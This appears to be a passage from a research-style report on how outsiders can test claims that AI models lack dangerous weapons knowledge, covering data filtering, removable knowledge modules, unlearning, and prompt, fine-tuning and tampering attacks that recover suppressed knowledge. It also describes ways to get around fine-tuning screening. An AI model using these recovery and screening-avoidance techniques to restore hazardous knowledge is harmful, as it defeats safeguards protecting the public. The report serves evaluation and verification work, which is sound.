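for every method *a*, including clever prompts and further training.

A model can meet this definition without scoring zero. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic. They measured each model's performance by its compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that a model trained on all the topics needed to predict the same text equally well. Models trained without stories about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on those stories, because predicting them mostly requires ordinary English. Similarly, a model trained without virology texts will get some virology questions right from general biology.

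A low score doesn't prove removal either, because the developer may have damaged the model's general abilities. A tester therefore needs *M₀* to interpret either result, and outsiders don't have it. Building it would require repeating the whole training run with the developer's data and methods. Roland and colleagues say that training several such versions is prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, so in many cases the developer probably doesn't have *M₀* either.

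OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. To assess the effect, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that hadn't had this reduction. After both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reduction, because o4-mini is a different model rather than a version of gpt-oss trained with the missing data restored. It also provides little evidence about the separate filter that OpenAI used to remove hazardous material, since o4-mini may have had a similar one.

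Outsiders who had the weights of gpt-oss couldn't tell how much filtering its training data had reduced its dangerous knowledge, because they had no unfiltered version to compare it with. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* reports no clear drop on any biology task and guesses that the filtering did very little, but still gives a 40% chance that it had a big effect.

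### Anthropic's filtering experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. To filter the data, the researchers used a classifier to score every training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. They tested both models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

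The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. This is decent evidence that filtering reduces what a model knows, though most of the margin remained. The unfiltered model was also weak. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scores 66.5% on the biology part of the same test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a frontier model.

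The study showed that a filter's accuracy on test documents is a poor guide to its effect on the model. The classifier that did best on labelled test documents was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the researchers added a prompted classifier as a second step to their chosen filter, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones used to test the classifiers. If a developer reports only that its filter catches 95% of harmful test documents, outsiders can therefore conclude little about how much dangerous knowledge the model has.

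An outsider who wanted to confirm the drop from 33.7% to 30.8% would need a fairly large test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of questions per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

With 0.337 and 0.308, this comes to about 4,000 questions per model, provided that each model gets its own random sample of questions. If both models answer the same questions, the tester needs fewer, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The number is then roughly

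*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If *d* is 20%, about 1,900 questions are enough, and if it is 10%, about 930.

Two sets of 4,000 short questions would cost less than $200 at the Fable 5.2 prices and answer lengths used above. But an outsider would normally have only one of the two models. With about 450 questions, they could show that a model with 30.8% accuracy does better than guessing, but they couldn't tell whether its extra correct answers came from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary science.

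Chen and colleagues left for later work the important question of how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore through prompts or fine-tuning.

### What developers disclose about filtering

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that the company filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI had therefore also filtered the data for at least one closed model. A commenter on *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how much data it had removed, how sophisticated the filters were or how much effort went into them. The commenter thought a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

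Descriptions of newer models are vaguer. In the training section of its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI mentions rigorous filtering to "mitigate potential risks" and classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. In its EU summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it filtered audio and video "for quality and safety". Statements like these don't identify a subject on which the model should do badly, so an outsider can't test them.

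Stella Biderman, who heads the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it" (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). Biderman attributes their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. Biderman worked on *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a public study of filtering, partly to make up for this secrecy.

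A developer can also leave out training that would build a skill. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that this Anthropic model is weaker at offensive cybersecurity and biological threats than the company's strongest models, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. A customer could measure the lower scores but couldn't tell from them whether Anthropic had left out documents, practice tasks or both.

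### Knowledge in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. A developer that wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a cheaper method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject.
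2. When the model trains on virology text, the general network and the virology modules work together to predict the next token.
3. The virology modules always learn from that text, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
4. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn, and a random subject's modules are sometimes switched on so that the network gets used to working with or without them.
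5. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules or switch them off.

In each of these layers, the output is

*h*_out = Σᵢ *mᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*h*_in)

where *E₁* is the general part of the layer, the other *Eᵢ* are the modules, and *mᵢ* is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The general part is always on. With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 possible configurations.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a subject's modules worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with little loss of general performance. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion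 parameters. Measured by the compute ratio, larger models fell further behind full-data models on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A removal can therefore meet the definition above even if customers can obtain more dangerous knowledge from each new generation of models.

The experiments also exposed a weakness in filtering. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the filter treated the unlabelled virology as general text. The filtered models then had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once labelled examples have made a module specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. The filter's misses also affect the definition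 of removal, because a model trained on filtered data is a fair *M₀* only if the filter caught nearly everything.

GRAM would make it harder for outsiders to interpret claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. By raising *mᵢ* from 0 to 1, the developer can restore the model's knowledge of a subject to about its original level without affecting the rest of the model. "This model lacks virology" could then be true for one customer and false for another using the same model at the same time. A test run from an ordinary account would apply only to the configuration that account received. A thief who copied the full set of weights would also get the virology modules, unless the developer had deleted them.

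Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers haven't tested it at frontier scale or worked out how it interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured how well the models predict text, not how well the models perform real tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with useful knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them.

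### What prompts have recovered

Outsiders can at least try to get a model to answer questions it supposedly can't. Researchers have done this with small open models after unlearning, where they knew what the original model could answer.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They reworded the questions as poems or conversations, translated them, replaced technical terms with variables, and put irrelevant text in front of them. One method, ELM, failed under these attacks. It had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to around 30%, but putting Hindi filler text before each question raised it back to 57.3%. The attack required only the ability to prompt the model.

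The other seven methods held up, but this doesn't prove that they removed the knowledge. Four of them had also lowered the models' general ability, so these models may have resisted partly because they were worse at answering any question. A method called RMU preserved general ability, but the resulting model often answered in the wrong format. Only 40% of its answers were one of the letters A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers counted every malformed answer as a 25% guess, which brought the overall score down to about 30%. Someone who saw only that score could easily mistake a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge.

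Token probabilities can in principle expose hidden knowledge, but they helped little here. When Jang and colleagues took the answer letter with the highest logit, out of four, as the model's answer, accuracy was nearly the same as for its written answers.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) recovered more with an automated search. It had one language model write attack prompts, scored the unlearned model's responses, kept the most promising prompts and asked for variations on them, using up to 4,220 prompts per question. On 100 WMDP biology questions, models unlearned with six different methods scored between 21% and 32% when asked directly. With REBEL, the success rate ranged from 31% to 93%. On TOFU, a test about invented authors, direct questions recovered less than 5% of the answers for every method, while REBEL recovered between 8% and 60%.

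The 93% is probably an overestimate of what an attacker could learn. The attacking model had the correct answer while writing its prompts, but a real attacker who had the answer wouldn't need the prompts. Each question also has only four options, so thousands of attempts may eventually push even a model that lacks the knowledge towards the right letter. This can't explain the whole result, because two of the six unlearned models stayed at 31% and 33% under the same attack. But Rybak and colleagues compared their attack with direct questions and repeated sampling, not with the same attack on a model that never learned the material, so nobody can say how much of the 93% was recovered knowledge.

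Their results show that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how well a method resists attack. Two of the methods, NPO and SimNPO, scored almost equally well on the standard WMDP measure, but attacks succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU the order was reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran similar attacks on a 3-billion-parameter model that they had first taught facts about 200 invented authors. They used four methods to make it forget two of those authors, then asked 40 questions in eight styles of attack, such as role-play and fake system messages. On average, the attacks succeeded 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning. Taken at face value, these results suggest that unlearning had little effect.

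These success rates are also hard to interpret. A language model graded the responses and counted an attack as successful if it scored leakage above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A human who checked ten responses agreed with the verdict on seven. In one response, the unlearned model wrongly gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the grader scored it 0.739. Other answers were correct but easy to guess, such as that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Attacks on a model that was never trained on information about these authors might therefore also have had a substantial success rate, but Gupta and colleagues don't report one for such a model.

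A few individual answers are stronger evidence than the averages. One unlearned model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence that nobody would guess from the prompt. It described how an author's style had been shaped by their father's artistic skills and their mother's sociological expertise.

The language of the question can matter too, though not consistently. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made a Llama 3 model forget facts in English. The model passed a standard statistical test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. Gupta and colleagues, who used other methods and measures, translated their questions into seven languages and found leakage in only about 3% of responses, none of it in Hindi. Testers therefore can't safely generalise from one language or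 unlearning method to others.

### What a search can settle

A recovered answer can refute a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge if the answer is correct, too specific to guess and not supplied by the prompt or a search tool. The long sentence about the author's parents meets these conditions, but a correct letter on a four-option test doesn't, because it could be a guess. Even an answer that meets them wouldn't refute a claim like Anthropic's that filtering reduced the average score, because a model can know less and still know some things.

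A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose seven in eight models with suppressed knowledge would withstand a set of prompts, roughly as seven of the eight methods did in Jang and colleagues' study. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the knowledge is absent by at most 8/7, or about 1.14. Finding nothing with a stronger attack would be more informative, but REBEL's full 4,220 prompts would cost about $90 per question at Fable 5.2's prices. REBEL's multiple-choice version also uses the probabilities of the answer options, which most leading APIs no longer return. Lizzo and Heck conclude that trying more ways to reach information can provide better evidence that it is inaccessible, but testing can't certify that it is.

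A failed search for dangerous knowledge in a closed model such as Fable 5.2 may not have tested that model's knowledge, because a filter may have passed the questions to another model. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of virology questions is quite likely to be flagged, and later refusals would then reflect the account's history as much as Astra's knowledge. Repeating a few questions from a new account would help detect this, if the provider's terms allow it.

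If the developer offers fine-tuning, outsiders have a better test, which is how quickly the model relearns the material.

### Knowledge from search tools and prompts

A model with a search tool can look up information that its weights don't contain, and OpenAI's earlier work found that web browsing substantially raised scores on biology risk tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained their worst-case version of gpt-oss to browse.

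If a model trained on filtered data finds a protocol online and explains it correctly, the claim that the product can't help with the protocol is false, but the claim that the model's weights lack it may still be true. To test the claim about the weights, an outsider should turn off search and keep the material out of the prompt. Testing the claim about the product requires leaving on every tool that a real user would have. Developers often say only that a model "lacks" some knowledge or ability, so a tester may have to test both claims.

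A user can also paste virology papers into the prompt, and a capable model may work out the missing steps from them. On the forum LessWrong, someone discussing Roland and colleagues' work asked whether GRAM would still be useful if models could rederive whatever the developer had removed. The reply was that it would, because rederiving the material would take far more computation and because the developer of a closed model could monitor the prompt and intervene before the model gave dangerous instructions.

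Cost is a weak barrier to supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt, since a million tokens of papers would cost $8 at Fable 5.2's prices. Monitoring is a stronger barrier, because a prompt full of virology papers is easier to notice than a short question. However, the product's safety then depends on the developer's monitoring as well as on what the model doesn't know.

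## Fine-tuning as a test of whether knowledge was removed

A tester who can fine-tune a model can check whether knowledge was removed without finding the one prompt that brings out a missing answer. They can train the model on some of the facts it supposedly lacks and see whether it starts getting other, untaught facts right. If those facts come back quickly, the developer had hidden them instead of removing them.

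### How the relearning test works

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the test so that training would not give away the answers. With a comparison model added, it works as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model is supposed to have lost, such as the years of several hundred historical events. Nobody should be able to work out one of them from the others.
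2. Split the facts at random into a training set, *T*, and a test set, *V*.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on *V*.
4. Fine-tune the model on *T* only, then measure its accuracy on *V* again.
5. Do the same with a model that never learned any of these facts.

The test works because unlearning often trains a model not to answer a certain kind of question in general. Training on *T* reverses this, so the answers to *V* return too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found direct evidence of this. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, an unlearned model completed it with the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the answer's stock phrasing and left the fact in place.

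The comparison model shows how much of the improvement comes from something other than hidden knowledge. Suppose model A never learned virology, model B hides it, and both score 30% on *V*. After training on *T*, B scores 62% and A scores 36%. A has no hidden virology, so its six extra points must come from something else, such as learning the question format. That leaves about 26 points of B's gain as evidence of hidden knowledge. Multiple-choice tricks can also raise scores a lot. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

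Other tests train a model on the same facts they test, and count how many steps it needs to relearn them. Those results are harder to interpret because the training supplies the answers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a model, and it returned after one to three steps of training on the secret itself. But any model might learn a short string that fast. A probe of the edited model's internals still detected the secret perfectly, which was better evidence that the edit had not removed it.

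Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, would the weights after unlearning be predictably different? If not, they contain no information about the date. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the original weights and *U* the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on *V* serves as a stand-in. High accuracy on facts that nobody could guess means that the information is still there. Low accuracy means only that this training didn't bring it out.

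### Unlearned models recover quickly

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. They used historical dates, general exam questions, WMDP questions and invented birthdays, and compared three unlearning methods. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T* / accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same training

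For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88%. If the original model got 70% of four-option questions right, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 36%, which is far lower.

By contrast, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35% for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Many unlearning studies use invented people because researchers can easily control what the model learns about them. These studies may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge acquired from the web.

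Deeb and Roger tried to defeat their own test by making a model hide some birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. They expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. The test also can't be used for skills such as coding, which don't divide into independent facts.

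*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, made with eight methods. It used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering attack, which change a model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and five of the methods, along with a score for the quality of long answers.

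| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Long answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

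Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, and it had damaged the model's ability to write fluently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer Llama model. Models treated with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy after retraining, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A tester therefore has to check general ability here too. Newer methods haven't solved the problem either, since *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method degrades under relearning.

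### Models that never saw the material

Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers, some of which may have contained answers to the test questions, so the models could have learned those answers from the papers. *Deep Ignorance* makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the recovery, because it tested models that had never been trained on the material.

The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It trained one on unfiltered data. For others, it removed documents that a filter had flagged as relevant to biological threats and replaced them with other text to keep the amount of training equal. It then fine-tuned the models on papers from the same WMDP collection that Che and colleagues had used. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning through 10,000 steps and about 300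 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

*Deep Ignorance* also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. In models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, the biology knowledge quickly returned. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the articles weren't about biological threats, the knowledge that returned must have been in the model already.

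These models were weak by current standards. The team stopped adding training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and it acknowledges that other attacks might recover more knowledge.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which can remove a dangerous sentence from an otherwise harmless article and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

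They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. Among the largest models, one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as one unlearned with RMU, but one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. A tester who measured only the total retraining needed could easily confuse document filtering with unlearning. The early stage of fine-tuning was more informative, because the RMU model improved steeply almost at once while the filtered models improved gradually.

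Larger models needed fewer tokens to catch up, relative to the computing power used in their original training, whichever method the researchers had used. A threshold set on a small open model, such as "knowledge that returns within 100 steps was hidden", would therefore not carry over to a frontier model.

### What tampering predicts about prompts

Most customers of a closed model can't change its weights, so they may care more about whether some undiscovered prompt would bring out the missing knowledge. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning can help answer this, because it usually recovers at least as much as prompts do.

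On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. If these results hold for a closed model, a failure to recover knowledge by fine-tuning is good evidence that new prompts would fail too.

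Some gentler forms of tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, also helped predict which models would be most vulnerable to prompts. When Che and colleagues used several attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, including tampering attacks modestly raised the correlation between prediction and result, from 0.77 to 0.83. The link was weaker for the institute's private attack.

The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all of them are versions of one small model and most are snapshots of the same eight methods at different stages. Frontier models may behave differently.

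Fine-tuning can also greatly overstate what customers could get by prompting. With representation rerouting, the best prompt attack reached 28% and the best tampering attack 66%. The tampering result refutes the claim that the knowledge is gone, but it doesn't show that customers can reach it with prompts.

### Running the test through an API

Stanford HAI reports that researchers have shown customers can use fine-tuning services to remove a model's refusals. Providers therefore have good reason to screen fine-tuning jobs, and that screening would probably stop a relearning test on dangerous biology. Microsoft rejects a job if it finds harmful content in the training data, and tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI checks each tuned model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*.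 It may also restrict users who show suspicious biological or chemical activity, according to its *Safety checks*.

When a provider blocks a fine-tuning job, outsiders learn nothing about what the model knows, and customers can't always predict which jobs will pass. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user reports that OpenAI refused a training file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer describes a dataset that passed once and later failed with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

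A tester could avoid most of the screening by training on harmless text, as *Deep Ignorance* did with Wikipedia. This is probably a weaker attack than training on the subject itself. If the model's biology scores still jumped, that would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

Outsiders also have little control over the training. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which determine how much each step changes the weights, and took the best result from six passes through the data. OpenAI's customers can set the number of passes, the batch size, a random seed and a multiplier on the learning rate. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the same settings, but Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters. If fine-tuning through these services recovers nothing, the customer can't tell whether the knowledge is absent or the training was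 too weak to recover it.

OpenAI keeps checkpoints from only the last three passes through the training data, so a long job may leave no record of the early recovery that matters most. A tester can avoid this by running very short jobs. One pass through 64 examples with a batch size of 64 is a single training step, as in Che and colleagues' shortest attack. Microsoft allows batch sizes of up to 256.

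Microsoft also reports how well the model predicts a separate validation file after each pass. A tester who puts *V* in that file can see whether the correct answers are becoming more probable, even if the API returns no logprobs and the model refuses to answer.

Outsiders can partly make up for the missing comparison model by writing control questions in the same format about facts the model can't know, such as invented ones. If training on *T* raises accuracy by 30 points on *V* and by 5 points on the control questions, learning the format probably accounts for about 5 of the 30 points. But the control questions don't measure how much real virology a filtered model could work out from general biology.

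The training may also teach the model the facts being tested. Facts within one subject tend to overlap, and Deeb and Roger had to remove WMDP questions that relied on the same information as others. The risk is probably greater with a frontier model, which can infer more from each example. If *T* includes most steps of a laboratory method, the model may deduce the remaining step, which is in *V*, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the model already knew it.

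### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 with GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4o a year later (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). The newest models it covered were the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, all from April 2025, and it never extended to GPT-5 or its successors. A customer complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that this left little freedom to experiment.

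OpenAI is closing the service in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives that date as 23 October 2026 for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models shut down on 14 January 2027, so a researcher who starts a fine-tuning job on the last possible day will have about a week to test the result.

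Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, still offers fine-tuning for GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. It has extended training for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini only for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft says training on GPT-4.1 will end no earlier than 14 April 2027, and customers can run the tuned versions until 14 October 2027. It also offers fine-tuning for several open models, but researchers can download those and train them without any provider's permission.

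The newest closed model on Microsoft's list is GPT-5, from August 2025, and neither company's list includes any GPT-6 model. Microsoft lets only approved customers fine-tune GPT-5, and only through reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a program scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This could suit a relearning test because the customer doesn't have to show the model the correct answers. But if the model never answers correctly, there is nothing to reward. And if the questions have four options, the model will gradually learn from the scores which letter is right.

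### A fine-tuning service for researchers

A service could let approved researchers run this test on current models without giving them the weights, but it would need to differ from commercial fine-tuning services in several ways.

Researchers would need a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off. The provider would also have to let them train on material that its screening normally rejects. In return, the tuned models could stay on the provider's computers, with access logged and every copy deleted after the test. This would be risky because a successful test produces a model with its dangerous knowledge restored. But developers already keep helpful-only models inside their companies, so they have experience guarding something similar.

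The researchers would also need to set the learning rate, choose which weights to train, save the model after each of the first few steps and read its token probabilities. The test would take little computation. Deeb and Roger's search over six learning rates and two splits amounts to 12 short training runs, or about 45,000 passes over single questions.

A comparison model would be harder to supply. For an unlearned model, the developer could provide the version from before unlearning, which is enough to calculate a recovery rate. For a model with removable modules, such as GRAM's, the developer could switch the module back on. For a model trained on filtered data, the developer could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, as Anthropic did in its filtering experiment, and let outsiders fine-tune both. That would test the filter but wouldn't show exactly how much knowledge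 it had kept out of the full-size model.

The researchers should keep *V* secret until the test is over. A developer that had the questions in advance could train the model to hide those particular answers, and training on *T* might not undo this. If a developer won't allow tests on dangerous subjects, it could use the same method to remove a harmless one, such as medieval history, and let outsiders try to recover it. If they succeeded, that would show that the method can leave knowledge behind. If they failed, that would be weaker evidence that the method removes knowledge of a dangerous subject such as virology.

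## Re-running a developer's evaluations through an API

Many of the numbers in a system card look easier to check than a claim that the model doesn't know something. If a developer reports that its model answered 80% of a test's questions correctly, a customer can send the model the same questions and count the right answers. The customer's score may not be exactly 80%, because the model may answer differently each time. Reproducing a score means following the same procedure on the same model and getting a result close enough for chance to explain the difference.

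On a small test, chance can explain quite a lot. Say the developer's 80% came from 200 questions and a rerun on 200 questions gives 75%. If each run used its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.042

The gap of 5 percentage points is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. The rerun therefore doesn't refute the developer's score, but it supports it only weakly, since 75% on 200 questions is also compatible with a true score of 70%. A tester would need about 1,100 questions per run to tell 80% from 75% reliably.

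A developer could make small reruns more informative by publishing its result on each question. Suppose both runs use the same 200 questions, and the number of right answers drops from 160 to 150. If 15 questions went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, the drop is probably real, because 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. If 25 questions got worse and 15 got better, chance remains a plausible explanation, because 40 tosses would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. A tester who has only the two overall scores can't distinguish these cases.

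### Conditions that have to match

These calculations assume that the two runs differ only by chance. In practice they can differ in at least seven other ways.

| Condition | How a mismatch can change the score | What an API customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The developer may have tested an earlier version | Request a dated version, if the API offers one |
| Harness | Tools, memory and retries affect how far a model gets in a long task | Copy the harness, if the developer publishes it |
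| Reasoning budget | A model often does better when it can write more before answering | Use the same effort setting and token limit |
| Number of attempts | The best of several attempts beats a single one | Use the same number and the same rule for combining them |
| Grader | Graders disagree about partial answers, unfinished tasks and cheating | Use the same instructions and the same grading model |
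| Test questions | Other questions may be harder, and the model may have seen public ones in training | Nothing, if the developer keeps them private |
| Safeguards | Refusals and fallback models lower scores | Apply for reduced safeguards, if the developer offers them |

Allowing more attempts per problem can alone greatly raise a model's score. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and a problem counts as solved when any of *k* independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one attempt and about 94% for four.

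The token budget also affects scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the most the model can do. It also recommends that evaluation reports give the reasoning setting, harness, safeguards, retries and cost, where security and confidentiality allow. An outsider with all these details would have most of what they need to rerun the evaluation, but would still need the questions and the model version.

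### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs the official tests. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which in November 2026 scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one. Someone who knew only about the 100% and reran the test with the standard harness might conclude that the published score was false.

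The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between requests. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted harness also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

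The two scores from the official harness differed because 7.8% came from ARC Prize's semi-private games and 13.3% from the public ones. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% therefore means comparing results from different games as well as different harnesses.

Reasoning effort also had a large effect, but only in one harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra. With the standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, more than at low effort, so a tester couldn't have inferred the score at one setting from the scores at neighbouring settings. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

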